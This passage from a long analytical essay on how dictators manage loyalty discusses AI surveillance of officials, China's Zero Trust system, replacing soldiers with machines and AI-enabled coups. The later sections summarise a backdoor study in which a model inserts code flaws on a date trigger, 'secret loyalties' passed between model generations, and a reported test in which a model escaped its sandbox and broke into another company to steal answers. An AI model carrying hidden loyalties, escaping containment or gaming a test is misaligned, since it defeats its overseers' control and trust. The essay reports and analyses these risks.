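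In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists calls the original a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. The model's main prediction fits a pattern many scholars have noticed. Egorov and Sonin (2024) write in their survey *Authoritarian Institutions* that dictators end up, almost as a rule, short of information and surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates.

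### Whom dictators appoint

Some of the best evidence comes from Argentina's military dictatorship of the 1970s and early 1980s. An official in Buenos Aires told the political scientist Adam Scharpf that the intelligence officers who did the regime's worst work were essentially fools, according to La Nación's *Muchas veces las democracias mueren en los recursos humanos*. Scharpf took this for an insult, then realised that the man meant it literally. In their book *Making a Career in Dictatorship*, Scharpf and Christian Glässel, also a political scientist, studied the careers of the regime's officers and found that those who had performed poorly filled the ranks of the secret police, where they won promotions they would never have received in the ordinary hierarchy.

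These officers stayed loyal because the regime offered them careers they could not have had otherwise, so they did not need to be fanatics or to fear for their lives. This fits Zakharov's explanation better than Egorov and Sonin's, since their loyalty did not depend on how well they could judge a plot. Argentina was also ruled by a junta, which had different worries from a single ruler.

In Russia, Ora John Reuter and Graeme Robertson found in 2012 that the Kremlin tended to reappoint governors who delivered votes for United Russia, and that economic performance made little difference. In a 2015 study of China, Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim found that economic growth did more for a provincial leader's chance of promotion if he had a personal connection to one of the country's top leaders. They suggest that such connections make loyalty more certain, so the top leaders can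 reward ability.

### The case for monitoring

Personal connections can reassure a ruler about only a few people. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that AI could ease the trade-off for many more subordinates, by letting rulers watch them more closely or replace some of them with machines. Gunitsky makes the same distinction in an academic paper on autocratic resilience, which calls the closer watching "alignment via monitoring."

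Dictators have long used informants to watch officials, but informants may lie to protect a friend or ruin a rival. Software can detect changes in an official's spending or meeting schedule without relying on informants. The ruler could then appoint able people and expect to find out early if one of them turned against him.

The vizier example shows why even imperfect monitoring might be enough to keep an able aide loyal. Without monitoring, the aide joins a plot that he thinks has an 86 percent chance of success. If the ruler's software exposes one plot in five before it starts, the chance falls to 69 percent, just under what he needs to join. Even if 60 percent of plots were strong, exposing a quarter of them would be enough. This assumes that an able aide is no better than a mediocre one at hiding from the software.

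Monitoring can also make officials obey orders they would otherwise obstruct. Civil servants who dislike an order can delay it, leak it or quietly fail to carry it out. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that they can do this because politicians cannot see everything officials do and think. States now collect more data on their own staff, and AI can merge records that used to sit in separate systems. A late file means little by itself, but the official looks like an opponent if the personnel system also shows sick leave on the day of a raid and the phone log shows a call to a journalist.

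Nagawa draws on cases from democracies and authoritarian regimes. She worries that illiberal leaders can now identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal, and she wants stronger legal protection for civil servants. The effect on a dictator's survival is less clear, because officials who are slow to carry out orders sometimes protect him from the consequences of his worst ones.

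### Zero Trust

China has tried this kind of monitoring on its local officials. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's internal control bodies developed a system that its researchers called Zero Trust. The fullest public account is Chen's (2019) South China Morning Post article, *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*.

The system could search more than 150 protected central and local government databases. It used them to map each official's network of relatives, friends and other contacts, then looked for unusual events anywhere in that network, such as a jump in bank savings, a new car or a bid for a government contract in a relative's name. It calculated the probability that an event was corrupt and alerted the authorities if the result passed a set level. Researchers found it particularly useful for property transfers, construction projects,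 land purchases and house demolitions.

Disciplinary officials spent many hours labelling unusual entries by hand to train the system, and people checked its results. Zhang Yi, a disciplinary official in Ningxiang, in Hunan province, told Chen that his agency used the output only as a reference and that humans always made the final decision. This was necessary because the software gave poor explanations of how it had reached a conclusion. One researcher said the software was right in most cases.

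From 2012 to early 2019, Zero Trust caught 8,721 government employees for offences including embezzlement, abuse of power and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. Zhang said the aim was to save officials at an early stage of corruption, and a computer scientist on the project said a superior might contact an official before he made bigger mistakes.

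That total does not show that Zero Trust caught more people than ordinary inspectors would have. The software accounted for roughly 0.6 percent of the more than 1.4 million people the party disciplined over about the same period, while the trial covered about 1 percent of the country's administrative area. The trial areas were poor, though, and may have had fewer officials than average. The researchers also did not report how many of the officials it flagged were later cleared by inspectors.

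The developers had limited the trial to 30 counties and cities, far from the centres of power, to avoid provoking large-scale resistance among bureaucrats, especially the most powerful ones, but they still met resistance. A disciplinary official in Xiushui county, Jiangxi province, said that nobody was willing to hand over the necessary data, though people usually complied with a little pressure. Some officials objected that no law or regulation allowed a computer to search sensitive databases. Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan, switched the system off. Zhang said his agency was one of the few still using it and was under enormous pressure. The researchers saw little or no hope of extending it nationwide.

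Gunitsky and Schneier think the system probably worked too well for the local governments to tolerate. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from people who built or ran the system, and none of the local authorities answered Chen's requests for comment. A county could also have had honest reasons to drop software that could not show why it had flagged an official and had no clear legal basis. Either way, the officials it monitored were able to switch it off, and Beijing did not stop them.

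### What inspectors use now

The party has since brought AI back into anti-corruption work. In January 2025 Xi called for a larger set of anti-corruption tools, and the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the party's main anti-corruption body, endorsed the use of big data. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) describes a campaign that by that March was using tools such as DeepSeek's language model.

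Much of the new work concerns public contracts. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, and seven other agencies have issued guidelines for AI systems that flag suspicious bidding documents and supervise the committees that choose the winners, according to StratNews Global's *Xi Pushes AI to Root Out Bidding Corruption*. The systems are also supposed to pass clues about bid-rigging to the authorities that enforce discipline and the law. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that inspectors in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, an administrator of state-owned assets, in January 2025 after AI flagged the tendering for several public projects. They found that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan in bribes. State television featured the case in a documentary series, so it may not be typical.

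Yang (2026) reports in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* that the discipline commission's annual session in January 2026 promised a digital inspection and supervision system and stressed "law-based" use of technology. Zero Trust lacked a clear legal basis, which was one of local officials' objections to it, and clear rules could remove that objection.

Supporters of the party see these systems as a restraint on the powerful. Xiong, in *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, writes that Zhejiang's system watches holders of public power, warns them only when they depart from established norms, and leaves ordinary citizens alone. That may be true of Zhejiang, but the same party-state uses other systems to watch citizens, including the policing platform in Xinjiang. The warnings also go up the hierarchy. A county head answers to a superior, but the general secretary has only colleagues, and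 no public evidence suggests that they receive alerts about him.

### Finding the ruler's own supporters

In a regime that runs on patronage, a ruler can't use corruption software to tell friends from enemies, because officials enrich themselves with his permission. Suppose that 1,600 of his 2,000 most senior people take bribes, and that the software correctly classifies 99 percent of both the guilty and the innocent. It will flag 1,584 guilty people and only four innocent ones. The list is almost perfectly accurate, but removing everyone on it would leave him without most of his senior officials.

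The ruler therefore has to choose whom to punish. Research on Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign suggests that punishment can be selective even when a campaign is partly sincere. In a 2018 working paper, Peter Lorentzen and Xi Lu found evidence of a real effort to reduce corruption and strengthen promotion on merit. But they also found that personal ties to Xi Jinping seemed to protect officials from investigation, while ties to the other top leaders did not.

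Selective punishment can strengthen a ruler by giving his supporters more to lose if he loses power. An official with a damaging file is safe only while the present ruler chooses to ignore it, and cannot be sure that the next one will do the same. The many Zero Trust cases that ended in a warning may therefore have been useful to the ruler as well as lenient. There is no evidence that anyone used those warnings for blackmail, but a ruler could use similar records that way.

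The method works only if supporters trust the ruler to leave them alone. If they come to believe that he is working through the list, each has a reason to move against him first, as in the earlier cases of purges. Whoever maintains the list also gains power, because they can add or remove names.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A search for disloyalty has the opposite problem, because few people are plotting at any one time. Software that is right 99 percent of the time would flag 99 of every 100 disloyal people and clear 99 of every 100 loyal ones.

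| | 2,000 senior people | One million citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Disloyal | 20 | 100 |
| Disloyal people flagged | about 20 | 99 |
| Loyal people flagged | about 20 | 9,999 |
| Share of flagged people who are innocent | 50% | 99% |

The software is equally good in both columns, but the results differ because one senior person in 100 is disloyal, compared with one citizen in 10,000. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) uses the same rate for citizens and concludes that false alarms would overwhelm security services. It argues that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic.

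If the software were right 99.99 percent of the time, the same principle would hold, but about half the flagged citizens would be real opponents. A second check would also help. Inspectors could examine 40 senior people one by one, and if the software and the inspectors were each right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, only about 1 percent of those who failed both checks would be innocent. Inspectors could hardly examine 10,000 citizens this way, and even if they did, about half of those who failed both checks would be innocent. AI therefore looks more practical for detecting disloyalty in the elite than in the population.

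The second check is rarely independent. An inspector who knows that the software has flagged someone may look for evidence that confirms it, and may fear the consequences of clearing a person who later rebels. Even the 99 percent figure is generous, because corruption leaves bank transfers and property deeds, while a general who dislikes the president may leave no record at all. Developers also need known cases to train the software on, and the plotters a ruler knows about are mostly those who made mistakes.

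A ruler can reduce false alarms by setting the software to flag only the strongest suspicions. Suppose it then catches 60 percent of the disloyal and wrongly flags one loyal person in a thousand. If 20 of the 2,000 senior people were plotters, it would flag 12 of them and about two innocent people, and miss the other eight plotters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice between false alarms and missed plotters the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Nikolai Yezhov, who ran Stalin's secret police during the purges of 1937 and 1938 and was shot on Stalin's orders in 1940, is said to have preferred that ten innocent people suffer rather than one spy escape.

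The 20 innocent senior people in the table may be more dangerous to a ruler than the 9,999 innocent citizens. A shopkeeper who loses his travel permit by mistake can do little alone, though many such mistakes can build up into public anger. A wrongly accused general has troops, and a wrongly accused banker can move money abroad or pay for somebody else's coup. Both were content with the regime before the accusation, but now they have a reason to join the real plotters.

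In the mid-eighth century, the Chinese general An Lushan commanded more than 150,000 soldiers in the north-east. The chief minister, Yang Guozhong, repeatedly told Emperor Xuanzong that An was planning to rebel, and in 755 had some of An's associates in the capital arrested. An rebelled that December, and his army took the capital the following summer. Historians disagree about whether he would have rebelled anyway, so the accusation may have been true, false or self-fulfilling. Because a general preparing to defend himself looks like one preparing to attack, a ruler who received such a warning from an AI system would face the same difficulty.

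When Zero Trust flagged an official, a superior would quietly warn him. That can work with a county official who has taken a bribe, but a general would learn that the ruler suspects him while he still commands troops. Moving him to a post without troops first is safer, though other generals will notice if this happens often, and the ruler loses a loyal commander each time the software is wrong.

### Gaming the measure

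Officials change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An official who learns that inspectors look for sudden savings and new cars can take his bribe in cash, or register a flat in the name of a friend of a friend. Software that learned from old cases will miss him until inspectors catch someone else doing the same thing.

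Zero Trust had some defences against this. It compared information from different sources and flagged discrepancies when officials made up data. It could also use satellite images to investigate whether an official had embezzled the money for a village road. A measure of loyalty is much harder to check against outside evidence. In 2019 the Communist Party launched an app, Xuexi Qiangguo, which awarded points for studying Xi's speeches and party news, and many offices expected their staff to collect a certain number. Programmers soon published software that earned the points automatically.

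The officials who supply the data have reasons to distort it. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, local officials may suppress alerts when the leadership demands stability and exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. The companies that sell the software may overstate its accuracy. Some officials also use the tools for their own purposes, as when authorities in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' covid health codes red in 2022 to stop them travelling to a protest. A plotter within the elite could get a loyal rival into trouble by telephoning him often.

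Able officials will probably learn to do this fastest. The vizier who can tell a strong plot from a weak one is also likely to work out which of his calls and payments the software records. In the earlier example, he stayed loyal when the system exposed one plot in five. If he can cut his risk of exposure to one in ten, his chance of success rises to 77 percent and he joins the plot. A ruler who relied on such a system to hire abler people could therefore appoint those best able to evade it.

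## Replacing officials and soldiers with machines

A ruler who can't be sure of catching disloyal officials may prefer to replace them with machines, which Gunitsky calls "alignment via substitution". He and Schneier give an example from Russian television in Schneier's *Essays* (2026). In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign telling viewers not to believe propaganda. In October 2024 the propagandist Margarita Simonyan told an interviewer that a growing number of anchors on the state network RT were not real people and that AI had generated their faces and voices. A generated anchor can't protest on air or resign, but an editor like Ovsyannikova could still change its script.

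Officials in two countries have talked about replacing far more people. Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told a Moscow forum in 2025 that AI could replace half or slightly more of the country's officials. In 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. The first figure is an estimate and the second a target, so neither is evidence that the replacement works. Both men were also talking about government offices, not the people with weapons, who are best placed to remove a ruler.

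### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler needs strong armed forces to defend against rebels and invaders, but forces that strong can also overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. In Niger in 2023, the president's own guard overthrew him.

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) argues that serious enemies may make the dilemma easier to live with, because officers who seize the state also have to defeat its enemies. In the earlier example, a general joined a coup if its chance of success was above 70 percent, so in peacetime he would join one with an 80 percent chance. Now suppose rebels are advancing on the capital, and an army that has just fought over the palace would beat them only 60 percent of the time. His chance of taking power and keeping it is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent. Loyalty is worth less too, because the rebels might win anyway. If a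 united army would beat them 90 percent of the time, staying loyal is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, which lowers the chance he needs to 63 percent. That is still above 48 percent, so he stays loyal.

The Sahel is a hard case for this argument. Officers in Mali and Burkina Faso overthrew their governments between 2020 and 2022 while jihadist insurgents were gaining ground, and they cited their governments' failure against the insurgents as a reason. They may have believed they would fight better without the politicians. If so, a strong enemy makes a coup more attractive.

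Soldiers can also betray a ruler without staging a coup, by staying in their barracks while a crowd or a rebel army brings him down. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that this is the main reason for a dictator to fear a competent army. Such an army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers have little reason to risk their lives for the current ruler.

Egypt's generals let Hosni Mubarak fall in 2011 after 18 days of protests, governed the country themselves for more than a year, and kept their budget and businesses. In Syria, many senior commanders came from the Asad family's Alawite minority and expected to have no place if the opposition won. They fought for more than 13 years, until the army collapsed in late 2024.

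The table applies the earlier payoffs to an uprising. An officer who fights for the ruler gets 4 if the uprising fails and −10 if it succeeds. If he stands aside, his payoff is what he expects to receive from the next government.

| Army and opponent | Chance of beating the uprising | Value of fighting | Value of standing aside | Does the army fight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able army, moderate uprising | 80% | 1.2 | 3 | No |
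| Weak army of loyalists, moderate uprising | 60% | −1.6 | −5 | Yes |
| Able army, radical uprising | 80% | 1.2 | −10 | Yes |

The able army would probably defeat the moderate uprising if it tried, but it doesn't, so the ruler is safer with the weak army. Paine concludes that rulers put competence first only when they face a radical movement that threatens everyone in the regime.

An automated army appeals to a ruler in large part because machines, unlike soldiers, have no careers or families to think about under the next government.

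### Rival forces

Until now, rulers who distrusted their armies have often built another armed force to balance them, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police or a militia. This is among the most common forms of coup-proofing, or measures that make a coup harder. Using yearly data on countries' security forces and 16 case studies, De Bruin (2018) found in *Preventing Coups d'état* that coup attempts are less likely to succeed where such forces exist.

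Rival forces might protect a ruler by making it harder for plotters in different services to coordinate, or by giving some soldiers a reason to fight the plotters. De Bruin found that the effect came mainly from soldiers who resisted. Guards whose pay and status depend on the ruler stand to lose both if he falls.

South Vietnam shows how a ruler's measures against a coup can protect him but also make him enemies. In the 1950s American advisers built an army there modeled on their own, professional and supposedly outside politics. President Ngo Dinh Diem thought it might overthrow him, so he gave sensitive commands to political allies, set up several overlapping intelligence agencies and built a paramilitary Civil Guard. In November 1960 American-trained paratroopers came close to removing him, but the Civil Guard held them off until loyal troops arrived. Diem reacted with more purges, which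 made more officers resent him, and a coup removed him in 1963. The political scientist Adam Casey tells this story in the Democracy Paradox interview *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024).

Such resentment can provoke new coup attempts by the regular military, De Bruin (2020) reports in *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, which draws on data from 110 countries over fifty years. An earlier conference paper of hers found that the strategy frequently backfires in this way, according to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Presents on Coups and Civil War*. Syracuse University's *How to Prevent Coups d'état* summarises the book as concluding that the strategy is risky and may weaken regimes in the long term.

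Rulers still create rival forces because doing so can lower their risk of losing power to a coup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler without a rival force faces a coup attempt in 5 percent of years and half of the attempts succeed. His yearly chance of losing power to a coup is 2.5 percent. If a new guard raises the yearly risk of an attempt to 8 percent but only a quarter of attempts now succeed, that chance falls to 2 percent. However, his country now has a failed coup in 6 percent of years instead of 2.5 percent.

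The rival force may also turn on the ruler. Omar al-Bashir of Sudan built up the Rapid Support Forces from 2013, partly as a counterweight to the army. In April 2019 their commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, sided with the army when it removed Bashir. Four years later the two forces went to war.

An armed robot force under the ruler's command would be an extreme kind of rival force to the regular army. If it worked, it would fight plotters without needing pay or promotion. But robots could make the army unnecessary, whereas a palace guard takes only part of its money and prestige. Regular officers would therefore have a stronger motive for a coup than Diem's officers had, and the best time to attempt one would be before the robots were ready.

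### The argument that nobody could refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove a ruler's dependence on soldiers and officials altogether. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the consequences of very capable AI, and its main concern is that a small group, or one person, could seize power even in an established democracy. The reasoning also applies to a dictator who already has power and wants to stop sharing it:

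1. AI systems and robots come to do the work of officials, police and soldiers at least as well as people do.
2. Governments and armies use them in place of people, because they fear falling behind a rival, want to save money or have a leader who insists on it.
3. The systems obey one person, even when his orders are illegal.
4. The ruler then needs nobody who could refuse him, so strikes, desertion and mutiny lose their force. He can replace even the allies who helped him take power.

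The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is over whether they are true. Forethought supports the first premise with a forecast that by 2030, companies could afford to run millions or billions of AI copies around the clock if the systems have become as efficient as the human brain. The paper cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs 18 dollars an hour to operate and that large-scale production could bring this below one dollar. Forethought says all this requires AI far more advanced than that of 2025.

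*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the total mental work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total humans can do. Once the two are about equal, a century of technological progress could take less than a decade. The resulting dangers the paper lists include a takeover by the people who control the most capable systems.

Fast AI progress would change the contest between a ruler and his elite, because councils and conspiracies can't speed up to match it. In the earlier table, insiders had a period when they knew about a threatening system and could still stop it. If that period shrank from years to months, they would have less time to find each other and agree on a successor. A ruler who expected this might be more willing to risk pursuing such a system.

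Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to obey a single leader by default, since lawyers, engineers and the public will press for systems that follow the law. It describes how this could fail when tension with a rival power is rising. An army hurriedly buys robots to keep up and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. In a dictatorship, few people are in a position to ask which should.

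### Office work

AI can already do much of officials' work and can largely replace people in clerical tasks. The systems described earlier censor posts, rank suspicious tenders and choose whom to pay, and AI agents can take a file through many steps without help.

Governments have been slow to replace officials and soldiers with machines, and Russia has struggled even to connect its cameras to AI. The UAE, whose deadline is 2028, will be a better test because it has more money and fewer citizens than Russia, and its leaders have better access to advanced systems.

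Replacing clerks also removes a form of patronage. Government jobs are one of the main ways Gulf monarchies share oil income with their citizens. The UAE can afford to keep people on the payroll with little to do, but a poorer ruler would have to dismiss them and risk unrest. In Benin in 1989, unpaid government salaries were enough to set off strikes and protests against the regime.

Junior officials seldom have the power to remove a ruler, so replacing them protects him less than one might expect from how many of them there are. He gains obedience in routine matters. For example, an AI agent that processes arrest warrants won't deliberately lose a file to protect a neighbour. A law-abiding agent might still reject a warrant that lacks a judge's signature, unless somebody has removed that requirement.

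### The last mile

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI lets autocrats see far more than before, but they still need people to act on what it finds, and those people can shirk, disobey or change sides. "Last mile" is the delivery industry's term for the stretch from the depot to the customer's door, which is often the most expensive part of the journey.

Better surveillance can increase the need for such people. In the earlier example, software that was right 99 percent of the time flagged about 10,000 of a million citizens. If each arrest takes four officers half a day, arresting everyone on the list would take 20,000 days of police work. A thousand officers would need 20 days, working on nothing else. The regime could shorten the list only by missing more of its real opponents.

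Some punishments no longer need police. China bars people who ignore court judgments from buying plane and high-speed train tickets, and a booking system enforces the ban. A government that runs a payment platform like Venezuela's can cut off a person's income. Lian's argument is weaker for these penalties and strongest for physical force, which a regime needs when the threat of losing travel or income no longer deters people.

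The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence on whether machines can replace soldiers. Both armies use huge numbers of drones, some of which can steer themselves to a target a person has chosen. Russia still recruited several hundred thousand soldiers in 2025 because it needed people to hold ground, supply units and operate the drones. But controlling a crowd of unarmed people is easier than fighting on a front line, so machines may be able to do more for a dictator at home than they have done in Ukraine.

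A ruler could also benefit from machines that replace only some of his soldiers. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A military court sent him to prison, and the troops went in anyway because the leadership had plenty of other officers to lead them. Refusal brings down a ruler when it spreads, as it did in Romania that December.

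Suppose 200 drone operators could clear a square that would otherwise take 5,000 soldiers. The ruler then needs only 200 people willing to fire, and he can choose them for their loyalty and keep them away from the crowd. But they are harder to replace than ordinary soldiers, so they can demand more for their loyalty, like the scarce specialists in selectorate theory.

As of the end of 2026, no dictatorship is known to have reached even this stage. Machines cannot yet do a soldier's work, and there are still people who can refuse orders. But the number of people whose refusal matters could shrink long before it reaches zero.

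### Whom the machines obey

Forethought's third premise is that the systems do what one person tells them. In 2026 even their developers could not rely on this. In July OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test in an isolated environment with no internet access. The model got out and broke into another company's systems to steal the answers. Schneier and a co-author describe this as one of several incidents in which an AI completed its task in a way its controllers did not intend. OpenAI had switched off the model's usual safety filters for the test, and a ruler who wanted armed machines to follow any order would have to remove similar safeguards.

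If engineers solve this problem and the machines obey perfectly, they will also obey a usurper who gains control of them. If a plotter needs at least six of an army's ten commanders, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of joining him, his chance of getting enough of them is about 0.6 percent. If one person controls the whole machine force and has only a 5 percent chance of joining, the plotter's chance is about eight times as high. Real commanders watch each other and tend to join whichever side looks likely to win, so a human army is less safe than this calculation suggests. But a plotter still has to approach several people, any of whom may report him.

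Forethought describes other ways a usurper could benefit. Someone inside an AI project might be the only person with access to its most capable system, and could use it to plan a coup or design weapons before the ruler knew what it could do. A usurper might also hack the army's existing robots. He would not need to control all of them, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

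The hardest case to guard against is what Forethought calls a secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to follow its official instructions but serves somebody else's hidden purpose. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic built a simple version by training a language model to write safe computer code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A military robot with such a trigger could pass every inspection, then change sides on a given date.

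Forethought thinks the head of an AI project is best placed to build secret loyalties into AI systems, especially if AI has already replaced most of the project's staff. The head could tell the project's existing systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to the one after, without any human employee needing to know. The army could eventually buy systems with this loyalty built in.

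This is worse for a dictator than an ordinary plot because his security service has so little to find. In the earlier example, a plot that required ten approaches had only a 35 percent chance of staying secret from good surveillance software, but a single programmer with a hidden trigger doesn't have to approach anyone. His plot also doesn't depend on the courage of individual soldiers, because the trigger turns every copy of the system against the ruler at once. AI surveillance could therefore protect the ruler from his generals but leave him exposed to the people who wrote the software.

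Forethought recommends that outsiders inspect the training data and code for secret loyalties, that armies buy from more than one supplier, and that no single person be able to direct enough machines to stage a coup. It wrote these recommendations for democracies, but a dictator has his own reasons to want them. Buying from several suppliers, for example, would protect him in the same way as keeping a rival guard. But the limit on how many machines one person can direct would also prevent him from using them to do without his generals.

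A coup plotter faces similar risks. Forethought warns that he might rely on an AI system that only pretends to share his aims, and lose power to it after the coup succeeds.

### The engineers

Unless AI systems can look after themselves, a ruler who automates his state still needs people to maintain and retrain them. Gunitsky and Schneier argue that he ends up dependent on a much smaller group, whose work he can't judge. They call these people digital praetorians, after the Praetorian Guard, which protected Rome's emperors. In AD 68 the guard brought down Nero by going over to a rival, and he fled and killed himself. An engineer who favoured a challenger could similarly let a recognition system fail when the ruler needed it.

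Their main evidence is how Russia treated its technology workers, many of whom began to leave after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A decree in early March offered young employees of accredited technology companies a deferment from military service, exempted the companies from profit tax until the end of 2024 and promised their staff cheap mortgages. When Vladimir Putin ordered mobilisation that September, the defence ministry exempted technology specialists with a university degree who worked for such companies. Gunitsky and Schneier argue that these privileges were broad because a regime can't know in advance which engineers it will need and so has to keep them all.

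The facts are right, but a simpler explanation also fits them. Most of these people wrote software for banks, shops and factories, and Russia needed them to build replacements for Western products. The September exemption also covered staff of telecommunications companies, important banks and some news media, who had no control over the surveillance system. The government has since reduced the privileges, ending the cheap mortgages in Moscow and St Petersburg in 2024 and raising the companies' profit tax from zero to 5 percent in 2025. The episode is good evidence that skilled workers can bargain when they are able to emigrate, but it provides little evidence about whether they could threaten the ruler.

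Engineers also lack the weapons and commander that praetorians have. Jack Ma had more money and fame than any engineer, and he gave up control of his company without a fight. Engineers are more dangerous when they help someone who has troops. A general moving against the ruler may no longer need a rival service to stay neutral if he can find one technician willing to switch off its alarms.

A ruler could split the work between teams that check each other, but he would then need more engineers, and some countries have very few. He could instead let AI do the engineering, as Forethought expects AI companies to do. He would then depend less on people, but nobody would be left to notice if the AI were secretly loyal to someone else.

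### Foreign suppliers as guards

Most autocracies can't build the most capable AI systems themselves, so some of the people their rulers depend on will be abroad. Rulers have often preferred foreign guards. Byzantine emperors recruited Scandinavians into their Varangian Guard, partly because these men had no family with a claim to the throne. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy has staffed much of its police with Pakistanis and other foreigners. In 2011 reporters revealed that Abu Dhabi was paying $529 million to a company linked to Erik Prince, the founder of the security firm Blackwater, to form a battalion of foreign troops whose possible tasks included putting down internal revolts.

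Abu Dhabi's new data centre continues this tradition in some ways. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to run it. American staff are unlikely to join a faction of the ruling family. But they work for companies that must follow American law, and the centre needs advanced chips that the US government can refuse to license.

Schneier recounts that on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable model, the US government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from Fable and a closely related model. Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

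Washington acted because it considered the technology dangerous, and no government is known to have lost an essential service. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and other suppliers kept operating. Still, a state with agents doing half its work would need a substitute ready for each of them, and one night without a working palace guard may be enough for a coup. The fighting in Niger's capital in August 2026 lasted only hours.

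Studies of military aid are the closest guide to how much a foreign patron protects a dictator. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (Casey 2020) covers every autocratic client of a great power between 1946 and 2010. Support from the United States, France or Britain was not associated with the regime's survival, but Soviet support reduced the risk of collapse.

Casey's explanation is that Moscow gave its clients methods of preventing coups along with weapons. It reproduced its own system, in which the ruling party controlled the army. The United States wanted its clients to have professional armies independent of politics, which in a dictatorship meant a strong institution that the ruler did not control. In the interview with Democracy Paradox, Casey says that the military never ousted a Soviet-backed regime, while American-backed regimes suffered many coups. The Soviet method had a drawback,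 since Moscow also struggled to make its clients' armies fight well, as in Afghanistan.

Moscow may have chosen clients whose parties were already strong, and in Eastern Europe its own troops were stationed nearby. So some of the protection came from things a software supplier can't provide. It also depended on Moscow's willingness to continue. In 1989, several East European governments fell within months once it was clear that Soviet troops would not rescue them.

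An American AI company resembles the American advisers in South Vietnam more than the Soviet advisers elsewhere. It sells a capable system and has no particular interest in who governs the country that buys it. When the paratroopers attacked in 1960, Diem telephoned the American embassy and did not get the clear support he expected. In 1963, Washington backed the officers who overthrew him. A company might also hesitate during a coup, because the winner would be its next customer. If it adopted Forethought's proposal that AI systems should refuse to help with coups, its products would be less useful to plotters, but also to a ruler who wanted to purge his government by force.

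A supplier that wanted to keep a particular ruler in power could also design the system so that only he controlled it, train his staff to watch the generals and send its own engineers in a crisis. His protection would then be closer to what the Soviet Union gave its client rulers, but the supplier would know his secrets and be able to remove him.

A ruler can avoid both kinds of dependence by running a model whose files the developer has published, such as DeepSeek's, on computers in his own country. No foreign company could then switch it off. He would still need imported chips and his own engineers to run the model and search it for a secret loyalty.

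## What the ruler can know

A ruler with loyal guards can still lose power by misjudging his own country, and the people who could correct him have good reason to keep quiet. The more people fear a ruler, the less truthfully they tell him what they think and know, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. In his account, dictators respond partly by paying important supporters more than anyone else would offer, because they can't tell which ones are sincere.

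Another economist, Timur Kuran, studied the same silence among ordinary people. He calls it preference falsification when pressure from others leads people to state opinions in public that differ from their private ones.

East Germany shows how much this can hide. In January 1989 the party leader, Erich Honecker, said the Berlin Wall would still be standing in 50 or even 100 years. In May, the official results of local elections gave the approved candidates almost 99 percent of the vote. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces did not shoot. Honecker lost his post nine days later, and the Wall opened on 9 November. Kuran reports that when pollsters later asked East Germans whether they had expected such a revolution a year earlier, 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

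The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. It reported a good deal of discontent, but the country's leader, Erich Honecker, is said to have complained that its reports read like the West German press. He knew even less about his colleagues. On 17 October 1989 the prime minister, Willi Stoph, opened a meeting of the party leadership by proposing Honecker's removal, and the head of the Stasi supported him. Honecker followed custom and voted with the others, making the decision unanimous.

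Kuran explains such surprises with a simple model. Suppose ten people dislike the government, and each will protest once a certain number of others do. The first needs no others, and the rest need 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first person protests alone, nobody follows, and the country looks calm. Now suppose the second person becomes slightly bolder and needs only one other. He joins the first, which brings in the third, and so on until nine people are in the street.

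A ruler who measured discontent perfectly would have found ten unhappy people in both cases. He would also need to know how many others would have to act before each of them did, and people may not know this about themselves until they face the choice.

### Letting some people speak

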